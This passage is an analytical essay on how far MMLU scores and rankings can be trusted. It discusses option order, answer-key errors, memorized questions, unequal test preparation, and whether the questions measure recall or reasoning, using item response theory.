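Defenders of multiple choice can cite a century of its use in testing people. Chandak and colleagues trace the format to Frederick J. Kelly, who introduced it in 1916 as a fast and objective substitute for grading essays, and who later warned that such tests reduce learning to finding shortcuts. Educational researchers have nevertheless generally found that multiple-choice and written-answer scores correlate highly when both formats use the same questions, even if everybody finds writing harder. Alzahrani and colleagues note that reordering the options also tends to have only a small effect on people.

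A format effect doesn't change how models rank if it adds about the same number of points to every model's score, but often it doesn't add the same number. When Alzahrani and colleagues moved the right answers to A on the full MMLU, the scores of the eleven models they tested changed by very different amounts. Llama 2 7B rose from last place, with 41.8%, to first, with 66.4%, while the chat version of the same model fell from 46.4% to 30.8%.

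Putting every answer at A shows what can go wrong, but no real exam does this. Ordinary shuffling is a fairer test. In the same study, it left the two best models and the worst one in place but reordered several in between, and Yi-6B dropped from third to ninth. That experiment used only about 300 questions, so chance could reorder models a few points apart. Ok and colleagues provide broader evidence. In 15.4% of comparisons between two models on a benchmark, the rotation of the options changed which model scored higher, while the rest came out the same under every rotation. Correcting for letter preferences didn't change the 15.4% figure, but combining each order with its reverse reduced it to 10.6%.

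Removing the options changes rankings more systematically. When Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, proprietary chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. Several open models moved down, including a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its own reasoning model. The researchers find this plausible because companies tune chat products for free-form replies. Some developers have also prepared their models for exams more than others have, so the format may not affect all models' scores equally. The correlation in human testing comes from students whose preparation differs much less.

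Large differences between models mostly hold when the format or scoring method changes. LLaMA-65B beat LLaMA-13B by at least 11 points under each of Hugging Face's methods, and GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B kept their order when Hanna and Feng hid the options. Small differences are less stable. Claude 3 Opus led GPT-4 by 0.4 points in the developers' own figures and by 2.2 with Mai and Liang's standard prompts. Google's PaLM 2 led Meta's Llama 3 70B by 1.7 points in the reported scores but trailed it by 0.7 on HELM. When the leading models are within a few points of each other, the choice of prompt and scoring method can decide which comes first.

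## Wrong answer keys and models that have seen the questions

Errors in the answer key mostly lower scores, because models lose points for correct answers. A model that has seen a question before may answer it correctly without understanding it, which raises its score. Either problem can make the score a poor guide to what a model knows, and both affect some models more than others.

### Errors in the key

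In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) built MMLU-Redux by having 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 drawn at random from each subject. The experts first judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the answer key gave that option. They traced questions to their original sources where they could, and otherwise looked for evidence in textbooks and on government websites.

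After weighting each subject by its size, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error:

| Type of error | Share of all questions (%) | Example or typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47 | An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there |
| Several right answers | 1.54 | Two options are synonyms |
| Wrong key | 1.42 | A virology question describes a pandemic, but the key names something else |
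| No right option | 0.62 | The right option disappeared when someone cut five options to four |
| Unclear options | 0.44 | Faulty copying split one option into two |

The estimate is based on 100 questions per subject, so it could be off by about a point in either direction. Professional law accounts for roughly 30% of the estimated errors, mainly because it is by far the largest subject. Its questions are based on US law, but this isn't always stated. The experts found no errors in nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics.

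Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions and a wrong key in 33. One question asks for the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks, and the key's answer is to send European and American army teams to West Africa. Many of the other wrong keys are for easy questions, so Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when the questions were copied from a textbook's quizzes. The figure of 57 depends somewhat on who checks the questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, three annotators scored 0.67 on virology, compared with 0.92 on college chemistry.

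### What a perfect model would score

Subtracting 6.49% from 100% gives 93.5%, but this is too low as an estimate of the highest score a model could earn honestly, because a model can still get the point on many faulty questions. Suppose a perfect model always chooses a right option if there is one. It gets every sound question right and every question with a wrong key wrong. If two options are right, it has an even chance of choosing the one in the key, and if none is right, it has one chance in four. Its score in percent is then

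$$93.51 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.54) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.62) + 2.91\,u$$

where *u* is the share of unclear questions on which it chooses the key's answer. If it can only guess at these, *u* is a quarter and the score is 95.2%. If it always works out what the examiner meant, the score is 97.3%.

The same calculation for single subjects shows how much the type of error matters:

| Subject | Questions with errors (%) | Unclear (%) | No right option (%) | Several right (%) | Wrong key (%) | Perfect model's score (%) |
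|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 33 | 50–62 |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 81–93 |
| College chemistry | 25 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 76–78 |
| Professional law | 18 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 89–93 |

Logical fallacies and college chemistry have almost the same number of faulty questions, but the errors in chemistry are nearly all wrong answer keys and would lower a perfect model's score far more. In virology, the ten leading models that Gema and colleagues compared scored between 55% and 60%, which is within the range a perfect model would score with the faulty questions included. On the sound virology questions alone, they scored between 86% and 93%.

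The expert estimate of 89.8% doesn't include this loss, because it is based largely on results from the real exams, whose answer keys were presumably better. Experts answering MMLU's own questions would lose points on the faulty ones, as models do.

Gema and colleagues also say that removing the faulty questions changes how models rank, but their evidence for this is weaker. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rises from 16th place to first, but it was 16th among more than 50 models and is first among ten, tied with three others. Only 43 virology questions were sound, and the best and worst of the ten models are three questions apart on them. Some of the figures can't be right. GPT-4's accuracy on human sexuality supposedly falls from 91% on all questions to 43% on the sound ones, but 83% of the questions were sound, so no set of answers could produce both numbers.

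### Finding wrong keys by agreement

Checking questions by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to find the errors with models. Gema and colleagues had little success with the models of 2024. Claude 3 Opus, given Wikipedia passages to consult, flagged about 83% of the faulty questions but also flagged many sound ones.

A newer way to find wrong keys is to look for questions on which strong models all give the same answer and the key gives a different one. In a preprint of December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models gave the same answer on 69 questions where the key gave another. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong in every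 one. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other.

One of the questions asks what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. The listed answer is that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the textbook answer, since the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

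MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of the 63 wrong keys, and the other 29 were new. The models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, so the method found 40% of those errors. If it also found 40% of the errors that MMLU-Redux missed, there are about 70 such errors, which would nearly double the known number of wrong keys among these questions. This extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that the 1.42% estimate for wrong keys is too low.

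Agreement alone doesn't prove that a key is wrong, because models tend to share mistakes, so people still need to review each dispute. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which covers questions about images, found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with about 27% expected by chance. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions from MMLU-Pro on which eight candidate answers all agreed, and counted 17.7% of the shared answers as wrong, though some of those may be errors in the key. Yue and Vance's record was much better, probably in part because they used 12 models from three companies and because MMLU's questions are easy for such models.

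MMLU's errors are small compared with those in some newer and harder tests. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared 12 models on medical benchmarks and found 107 questions that every model missed. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer instead of the one in the key. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Sous had physicists review six benchmarks and found that most of the audited "errors" were faults in the grading, the reference answers or the questions. After the faults were corrected and the questions that nobody could repair were removed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

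### Memorized questions

Contamination in the strict sense lets a model memorize the questions, but people also use the word loosely for other kinds of exposure. A developer can train a model on similar questions, or choose training methods because they raise the score, without using any MMLU questions.

The possible gain from memorizing is easy to bound. If a model would answer a share *a* of the questions correctly anyway, and it memorizes the answers to a random share *m*, its score rises by

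$$m(1-a)$$

because memorizing only helps on questions the model would have got wrong. If it memorizes a tenth of the test, it gains three points at 70% accuracy but only one at 90%.

Outsiders rarely have access to a company's training data, so they have to look for signs of memorization instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tried three ways of doing this on six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B.

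Reddy M and Karmakar began by searching the web for 513 questions, nine from each subject. They flagged a question if the top five results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the text of the right answer. This flagged 13.8% of the questions, including six of the nine from philosophy. The search can't show whether a model trained on those pages, and it misses copies that the search engine doesn't return. They estimate that exposure added about four points to a typical score of 74%, but they calculated this by multiplying the score by the flagged share and a constant of 0.4, rather than measuring it. By the formula above, four points is about the most a model could gain by memorizing every flagged question.

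GPT-4o then reworded 100 questions in two ways. One version used entirely different wording, and the other described the key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. A model that relies on recognizing the text should do worse on both. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% with new wording and to 54.5% with indirect references. The largest drops, of almost 20 points, were in law and ethics.

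These results are hard to trust because the scores on the original questions are so low. GPT-4o mini got 52.9%, although OpenAI reported 82.0% for it on the full test. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got 29.2%, barely better than guessing. A fault in how the models' answers were read seems a more likely explanation for these scores than a lack of knowledge. GPT-4o also did nine points better on the reworded questions than on the originals. An indirect reference also makes a question harder for anyone, because the reader must first work out what it refers to.

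Their third test hid part of each question and asked the model to restore it. If a model can reproduce a wrong option word for word, it has probably seen the question, because knowing the subject isn't enough to predict which wrong answers an examiner chose. The models did this for 14.2% of questions on average. They restored a missing word from the question itself 47.4% of the time. The headline figure of 72.5% counts every question on which a model did either of these or reproduced at least half of a wrong option.

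That figure is too high as an estimate of memorization. The hidden word was always the longest one in the question, and a model can often infer a long technical term from the rest of the sentence. A model might also guess a missing option from the pattern of the others, such as 30 from 10, 20 and 40. Reddy M and Karmakar compared the results with random guessing, but they needed to compare them with results on similar questions written after the models were trained. DeepSeek-R1 never restored a word or an option exactly, which they take as a sign that it stores questions in a looser form. Given its score in the previous test, a formatting problem is at least as plausible an explanation.

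A model can also remember a question's text without remembering its answer. When Balepur and colleagues blanked out the options, the four open models they tested showed no sign of having memorized the letters of the correct answers.

Wrong keys offer another way to look for memorization. A model that has memorized a wrong key should repeat its mistake, while one that works out the answer should contradict the key. Gema and colleagues found that some models did as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic, and they suggest memorization as a cause. But most of the faulty questions in those two subjects have several right answers, so a model could match the key without having seen it. Yue and Vance found some evidence against memorization. On 34 of the 85 questions whose keys MMLU-Redux had corrected, none of the 12 models gave the original key's answer.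 Some of the models may still have memorized some of the other 51 keys.

New questions are the most direct remedy. MMLU-CF, a "contamination-free" version of MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions that its developers collected, checked and rewrote so that memorized text would be of little use. Reddy M and Karmakar report that models score lower on MMLU-CF than on MMLU and rank differently. The lower scores alone can't measure memorization, because the new questions may be harder. To separate memorization from difficulty, researchers would need evidence that people, or models that had seen neither test, do equally well on both.

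### Practice on similar questions

Searches for copied test questions cannot detect training on questions that only resemble the test. Such training is also legitimate, since a developer who wants a model to answer questions well has good reason to train it on questions and answers. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task", a term that covers any use of knowledge about the evaluation task during training. They stress that it is not malpractice, but it makes comparisons unfair when some models have had more of this training than others.

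The researchers could not remove the practice a model had already had, so they gave every model the same additional practice before testing it. They did this by fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training for a short time on a small, specialized set of data. A model that has already practised a great deal should gain little from this, while an unprepared model should catch up.

The comparison that matters most for MMLU is between older and newer models. Developers often describe progress by plotting accuracy against the amount of computation used in pretraining. In simplified form,

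$$\text{accuracy} = g(C) + \theta N$$

where *C* is the computation, *g* is the usual relation between computation and accuracy, and *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number *θ* is then the advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same computation. If *θ* is positive, developers seem to have learned to get more ability out of the same resources.

Before the extra practice, newer models had such an advantage on MMLU. Charts from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Hardt is a director, show that it disappeared afterwards, and old and new models followed the same curve. So the newer models' apparent efficiency came from better preparation for this type of test. Newer models may still have been better overall, since many of them also used more computation, and the extra practice did not remove that advantage.

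In the original results, small models stayed near chance and accuracy climbed quite suddenly once models were large enough, a pattern researchers call emergence. After fine-tuning gave the models equal practice, accuracy started rising at a much smaller scale. The small models apparently had some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't yet show it in the required form. Falcon-7B also scored higher when Hugging Face compared full answer texts instead of letters, which fits this explanation.

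One objection is that people use models as they come, so a test that cancels out a model's training in answering questions hides a real skill that a buyer would want to know about. This is fair if the buyer needs a model to answer exam questions. But if MMLU is supposed to indicate performance on other tasks, practice that helps only on this format makes it a worse indicator. The method also requires access to a model's weights or at least a fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't apply it to every commercial model.

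### Methods chosen for the score

A developer can also raise a model's MMLU score without adding any exam questions to its training data. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model on different mixtures of data and releases the one with the highest MMLU score. That version may be the best model, or its mixture may happen to suit MMLU. A search of the training data would find nothing suspicious, and rewording the questions probably wouldn't change the result. Giving every model the same practice before the test can show that a lead came from preparation, but not whether the developer trained on similar questions or selected the training methods that scored best.

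*Leaderboard Incentives* uses game theory to explain why developers keep doing this. It models them as players who choose how much to tune their models for a benchmark. The paper proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, which means that whatever the developers in the model choose, at least one could do better by changing its own choice. If the evaluator instead tunes all models in the same way before testing, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and in it the models rank by their underlying quality. These theorems describe idealized companies and don't measure how many points real ones have gained.

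### Hardt's argument about rankings

Moritz Hardt criticizes benchmark scores but also defends what benchmarks have achieved. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* reported that Hardt considers these tests "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Hardt explained his reasoning in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. According to statistical theory, researchers should lock test data away, because repeated use lets them fit their methods to it. Machine learning researchers instead put their test data on the internet and competed over it for years, yet in Hardt's account the benchmarks still worked.

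Hardt argues that benchmarks ranked models reliably even though their absolute scores were unreliable. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and developers often used it to choose designs for larger models. Yet models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that differs from ImageNet in almost everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. In image recognition, then, selecting methods by their test scores did not ruin the comparisons between models.

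Like Sühr and colleagues, Hardt doesn't think this stability carries over automatically to language models, because different models have trained on different data. A worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test", so Hardt recommends giving all models the same preparation.

There is now fairly broad evidence that this helps. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned models on each benchmark's own training questions before testing them. The study covered 61 models and 24 benchmarks. To compare the rankings from two benchmarks, they used Kendall's τ:

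$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of models in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs of models}}$$

The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, according to Paper Notes, a site that summarizes research papers. This means that two benchmarks disagreed about which of two models was better in 24% of cases before the models had equal practice, and in 12% afterward. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) got a similar improvement on two mathematics benchmarks without any training questions. It let models adapt to the task through reinforcement learning, which rewards some of their answers over others.

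These adjusted rankings compare models by what Zhang and colleagues call their potential, meaning how well they would perform after the same preparation. Published MMLU rankings aren't adjusted this way, so Hardt's argument supports the rankings evaluators could produce more than the ones companies usually advertise.

Hardt also warns that when a test combines many tasks into one ranking, the ranking depends more on irrelevant details as the tasks become more varied. On some popular benchmarks, adding weak models can change the order at the top. MMLU's plain average avoids this second problem because a model's accuracy doesn't depend on which other models are tested, but it is still sensitive to the subjects' unequal weights.

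### Effects on scores, rankings and trends

How much faulty questions distort an absolute score depends on how good the model is. They lower a perfect model's score by 2.7 to 4.8 points. A model that scores 92% has lost eight points, so roughly a third to three-fifths of its recorded mistakes may come from these questions. Random guessers lose nothing, because they have a one-in-four chance of matching the key whether it is right or wrong. A score of 99% would be suspicious, since a model could hardly get it without repeating wrong answers from the key. Memorization raises scores, and it helps weak models most, so the two faults don't cancel out in any predictable way.

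Key errors matter less for rankings, because they affect strong models about equally. If one model beats another by ten points on sound questions, wrong keys at the estimated rate of 1.42% would shrink the lead by only about 0.2 points. Wrong keys can still change the order of two models less than a point apart, especially if one has memorized the key. Unequal practice is a more serious threat to rankings, because it can raise one model's score by several points without raising another's.

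Trends in scores are the most vulnerable to practice, because developers have learned over time what the tests require. Stanford's AI Index measured progress by the size of the smallest model to score above 60%, and better preparation for exam questions probably explains part of the fall in that size. Near the top of the scale, errors in the answer key make scores understate progress, because they level off as they approach 95% to 97% even if models are still improving. A chart of MMLU results over the years is therefore likely to rise too steeply at first and flatten too early.

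## Whether the questions test recall or reasoning

A model that answers a sound question correctly, without hints or memorized text, may have recalled a fact or reasoned its way to the answer. The balance between recall and reasoning matters for the transfer assumption because reasoning skill helps more with unfamiliar tasks than knowing textbook facts does. Researchers have tried to measure this balance by letting models reason before they answer and by analyzing which questions are difficult for them.

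### What written reasoning adds

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro both with direct answers and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | MMLU, direct (%) | Change with written reasoning (points) | MMLU-Pro, direct (%) | Change with written reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | +1.5 | 53.5 | +19.1 |
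| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7 | −0.2 | 48.4 | +15.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0 | +1.4 | 47.5 | +8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6 | −3.9 | 31.5 | +3.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0 | −3.6 | 27.0 | +6.7 |

This contrast supports Wang and colleagues' complaint that MMLU mostly tests knowledge. A model does a limited amount of computation before each token, so it may not be able to finish a long calculation before it has to answer. Writing down intermediate results lets it build on them. Recalling the number of chromosomes in a human cell involves no intermediate results, so writing should help little. If written reasoning barely changes the total score, few of the questions can need long calculations.

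Neither the limited room for improvement on MMLU nor the number of answer options fully explains the contrast. GPT-4o already scored 87.2% on MMLU, but written reasoning also removed a smaller share of its errors there, 12% against 41% on MMLU-Pro. Even if faulty questions made up to five percentage points of its MMLU errors impossible to fix, that share would rise only to about 19%. Having ten options instead of four also makes gains look bigger, because random guesses are right less often, so replacing a guess with a worked-out answer adds more to the score. That would make the gain on MMLU-Pro about 1.2 times as large as the gain on MMLU, but GPT-4o's was almost 13 times as large.

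The choice of questions matters more. To build MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues gave MMLU to eight small models and threw out the 5,886 questions that more than four of them got right. This removed 57% of the history questions but only 16% of the mathematics. If GPT-4o gained nothing from reasoning on the discarded questions, which even small models could answer, its 1.5-point gain on MMLU would work out to an average of 2.6 points on the remaining 58%, still far below its 19.1-point gain on MMLU-Pro. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions Wang and colleagues added, which make up at least a third of the new test. Many of these are university science problems that require calculation. Careful comparison of the options may also help more on MMLU-Pro because each question has more wrong ones.

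Some MMLU questions need working out, but performance on them has little effect on the average score. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) looked for the MMLU questions on which written reasoning helped. They sorted questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response, as a rough test for mathematics. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. In Wang and colleagues' grouping, mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering make up about 15% of MMLU, so a ten-point gain on all of them would raise the total by 1.5 points.

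The same study also gives a reason to doubt that a question tests recall just because written reasoning doesn't help answer it. Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models on 20 datasets, and written reasoning made almost no difference on tests of commonsense and reading comprehension, even though those tests involve reasoning. It helped mainly with carrying out symbolic steps and keeping track of the results. A law question may require applying a rule to unusual facts, which is reasoning in the ordinary sense but leaves little to keep track of. So the 2024 results show that most of MMLU doesn't need long calculations, but they don't show that it tests recall.

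### Reasoning models

Many reasoning models released since then let the user set how much they reason before answering. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores with thinking mode off and on. The table compares scores at the lowest and highest settings on MMLU or its corrected version MMLU-Redux, on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

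| Model | Test | Lowest setting (%) | Highest setting (%) | Share of errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | MMLU | 85.9 | 90.0 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA Diamond | 67.1 | 80.1 | 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2025 | 50.4 | 92.5 | 85 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU-Redux | 89.2 | 92.7 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPQA Diamond | 62.9 | 71.1 | 22 |
| Qwen3-235B | AIME 2025 | 24.7 | 81.5 | 75 |

Reasoning still adds far more points on competition mathematics (over 40) than on MMLU (about four). But its effect on MMLU is no longer small. It removed about 30% of these models' errors, and GPT-4.1 mini gained even more points, seven, in Hanna and Feng's experiment. For Qwen3, reasoning removed a larger share of errors on MMLU-Redux than on GPQA Diamond, which people usually regard as a reasoning test.

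These comparisons probably understate the effect, because the lowest setting doesn't stop a model from reasoning. At low effort, gpt-oss still thinks briefly. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned off the thinking mode of several models and had GPT-5.5 judge whether the text before each answer contained a real step of inference. On MMLU, Qwen3-235B still wrote such a step in about half of its humanities and social science answers and in 86% of its STEM answers. When Lei and colleagues also told models to answer without any reasoning, four models lost an average of five points across MMLU and MMLU-Pro combined, and 12 points on mathematics problems without answer options.

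A question may test recall even if models answer it better when they think first. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions with reasoning on and off. Reasoning helped even when the question required a single fact, and questions labelled as complex benefited no more than simple ones. The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler, so the extra computation helped by itself. Real reasoning helped more, partly because the model listed related facts that led it to the right one. When it made up some of those facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also concludes that thinking mainly helps models retrieve facts they have stored.

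With reasoning models, the 2024 experiment can give the opposite result. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports on four such models that were given an extra instruction to think step by step. With it, gpt-oss-20b improved by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of trivia questions, but the instruction didn't help on competition mathematics, and three models got worse. The models presumably reason about mathematics without being asked, but do less reasoning when recalling a fact. If a gain from the instruction showed that a test measures reasoning, as the 2024 experiment assumed, trivia would count as the reasoning test.

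The effect on recall is smaller and less consistent in other studies. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 open models on 24 benchmarks with and without chain-of-thought prompting. With it, average scores on reasoning tests rose for 14 models, while average scores on knowledge tests rose for nine, which could easily be chance. Many of those tests were multiple-choice, and seeing the right answer among the options may already give a model some of the help with recall that it would get from listing related facts. So MMLU's gain from thinking probably reflects some reasoning, but nobody can tell what proportion from the gain alone.

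### Item response theory

Another approach is to study which questions models get right and wrong. Item response theory is a family of statistical models, developed for human exams, that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the pattern of answers. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a right answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

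Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a paper on educational data, defines *b* as the ability at which a student has a 50% chance of answering correctly. *a* is the question's discrimination, how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Ambiguous wording or lucky guesses can lower *a*.

Suppose model A has an ability of 0, about average for the group, and model B has an ability of 2. Question 1 is easy (*b* = −1) and separates models moderately well (*a* = 1). Question 2 is harder (*b* = 1) and separates them sharply (*a* = 2). For model A on question 2, *a*(*θ* − *b*) is 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, so *P* = 1/(1 + exp(2)), which is about 0.12. The other three probabilities follow in the same way:

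| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 12% |
| Model B | 95% | 88% |

The two models differ by 22 points on question 1 and by 76 on question 2, so question 2 gives far more information about which model is better, but plain accuracy counts both questions equally. In practice, researchers know only which questions each model got right or wrong, and they use a program to find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit those results.

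The formula gives each model a single ability for all questions. If science questions drew on a different ability from history questions, some models would do better on science than their *θ* predicts, and a version with two abilities would fit the answers better. Comparing the two versions therefore tests whether MMLU measures a single ability. The formula also lets the probability of a correct answer fall towards zero, although random guessing gets about a quarter of MMLU's questions right. A three-parameter version adds a minimum probability to account for guessing, which would raise model A's chance of answering question 2 correctly from 12% to 34%.

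### An audit of 1,000 models

The most thorough application of this theory to MMLU is Paquin and Jain's *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (September 2026). It covers the answers that 1,000 open-weight models on Hugging Face's leaderboard gave to all 14,042 questions in the released test set, about 14 million answers in all. The results support a much more modest claim than the abstract's statement that the MMLU score "primarily evaluates a model's factual retrieval capacity rather than its reasoning ability".

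Paquin and Jain first estimated every question's difficulty with the two-parameter formula. The estimates are very stable. When they split the models into two random halves and estimated difficulty separately in each, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. However, the models are less varied than their number suggests, because many are modified copies of one another and they come from only 50 combinations of model family and size.

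Paquin and Jain then used a program to compute nine features of each question's wording and tried to predict difficulty from them. One feature, meant to capture reasoning, is the length of the longest chain of linked operations in the text, with more weight for words that express a cause or condition. Two others, the density of named entities (such as people and places) and the rarity of the words, are meant to capture recall. The rest cover grammar, negation and how abstract the vocabulary is.

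Together, the nine features explained 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. A neural network given the whole question and its options explained only about 13%, and the subject alone explained about 14%. How hard a factual question is for a model presumably depends on how often the fact appeared in its training data, and the wording reveals little about that.

On questions not used to fit the formula, the features explained 7.3% of the variation in the 19 STEM subjects and 3.6% in the other 38. This difference may be due to chance, because when Paquin and Jain repeatedly picked 19 subjects at random, they found gaps at least as large in 8% of cases.

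Paquin and Jain's main evidence is that the same features predict difficulty differently in the two groups. Only one difference remained significant after they corrected for testing nine features and for the similarity of questions within a subject. Questions with more named entities were harder in STEM subjects, while entities made no difference in other subjects. They suggest that a name in a science question adds a condition, while in other subjects it helps the model recall the answer. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The software they used to find entities normally also tags numbers and quantities, so in STEM subjects the feature may partly count the figures in a calculation.

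Chain length, the feature meant to capture reasoning, mattered about equally in STEM and other subjects. An additional unit raised difficulty by 0.060 in STEM and by 0.062 elsewhere. If STEM questions tested reasoning and the rest tested recall, the effect should have been larger in STEM. Rare words, one of the two signs of recall, were associated with difficulty in STEM but not in other subjects, though that contrast is not statistically secure. But chain length may be a poor measure of reasoning. Once Paquin and Jain controlled for question length, it did not track the difficulty levels that people had assigned to the MATH competition problems.

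Subject is also only a rough guide to whether a question tests recall or reasoning. College biology counts as STEM and requires a lot of memory, while formal logic counts as a humanities subject. Medicine is outside STEM too, so the question about the patient who bled during thyroid surgery falls on the supposed recall side. Paquin and Jain acknowledge this and keep the original grouping so that they can't draw the boundary to suit their results. That is a sensible precaution, but it means the study compares ability in two groups of subjects instead of measuring recall and reasoning separately.

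### How far apart the two abilities are

To test whether MMLU measures one ability, Paquin and Jain fitted a version of the formula in which every model has separate STEM and non-STEM abilities. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.965. A simpler calculation, which compared equal numbers of STEM and non-STEM questions and corrected for measurement error, gave 0.977. Both correlations are below 1, so the two abilities are not identical.

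STEM and non-STEM ability are very closely correlated, though. The correlation is 0.965, so a model's non-STEM ability accounts for 93% of the variance between models in STEM ability. Paquin and Jain also hid 5% of the answers and tried to predict them. The version with two abilities did better, and the improvement was too consistent to be chance, but across roughly 700,000 hidden answers it raised the probability given to the actual result by an average of about 0.03%. One number therefore summarizes most of these models well.

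We cannot tell from a high correlation what the shared ability is. Recall and reasoning could be different skills and still both improve with pretraining computation, which Sühr and colleagues suggest is the common cause of benchmark scores.

Paquin and Jain also examine the effect of choosing models by total score. STEM accounts for 22.45% of the questions, so a ten-point improvement on STEM alone raises a model's total by 2.2 points, while the same improvement on all the other subjects raises it by 7.8. Of the 50 models with the highest totals, 46 were also in the top 50 for non-STEM subjects, but only 39 were in the top 50 for STEM. In their abstract, they present the 11 models (22%) that missed the STEM top 50 as a practical drawback of relying on the total.

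Most of that 22% would occur even if there were no difference between science and other subjects. A ranking based on fewer questions is less precise, so models near 50th place move in and out of the top 50 by chance. When Paquin and Jain drew random sets of questions as large as the STEM set, an average of 14.4% of the top 50 models dropped out. When they drew whole subjects at random instead, 22.4% did. By this measure, the STEM ranking differs from the overall ranking no more than a ranking on randomly chosen subjects would. Paquin and Jain report both controls and say that the 22% is not independent evidence of separate abilities, but they mention neither in the abstract.

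With equal numbers of STEM and non-STEM questions, the overall ranking still agreed slightly better with the non-STEM ranking (0.976) than with the STEM ranking (0.963). These values are from a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the top places.

The abstract also reports that stronger models lose more accuracy as STEM questions require deeper reasoning, but guessing could produce this pattern. Weak models already score close to the 25% they would get by guessing, so they have little accuracy to lose. The correlation between a model's ability and its sensitivity to the length of the reasoning chain was −0.77, but Paquin and Jain got an even stronger correlation, −0.90, when they simulated models with no real difference in sensitivity.

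They then added the guessing minimum to the formula, and a small effect remained. Suppose a model of average ability and a model one unit stronger each have a 50% chance of knowing the answer to a question. If the chain is one standard deviation longer, the average model's chance falls to about 43% and the stronger model's to about 40%. Given the doubts about what the chain measure captures, this is weak support for the claim that MMLU favours models that are good at retrieval.

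### Where the total score misleads

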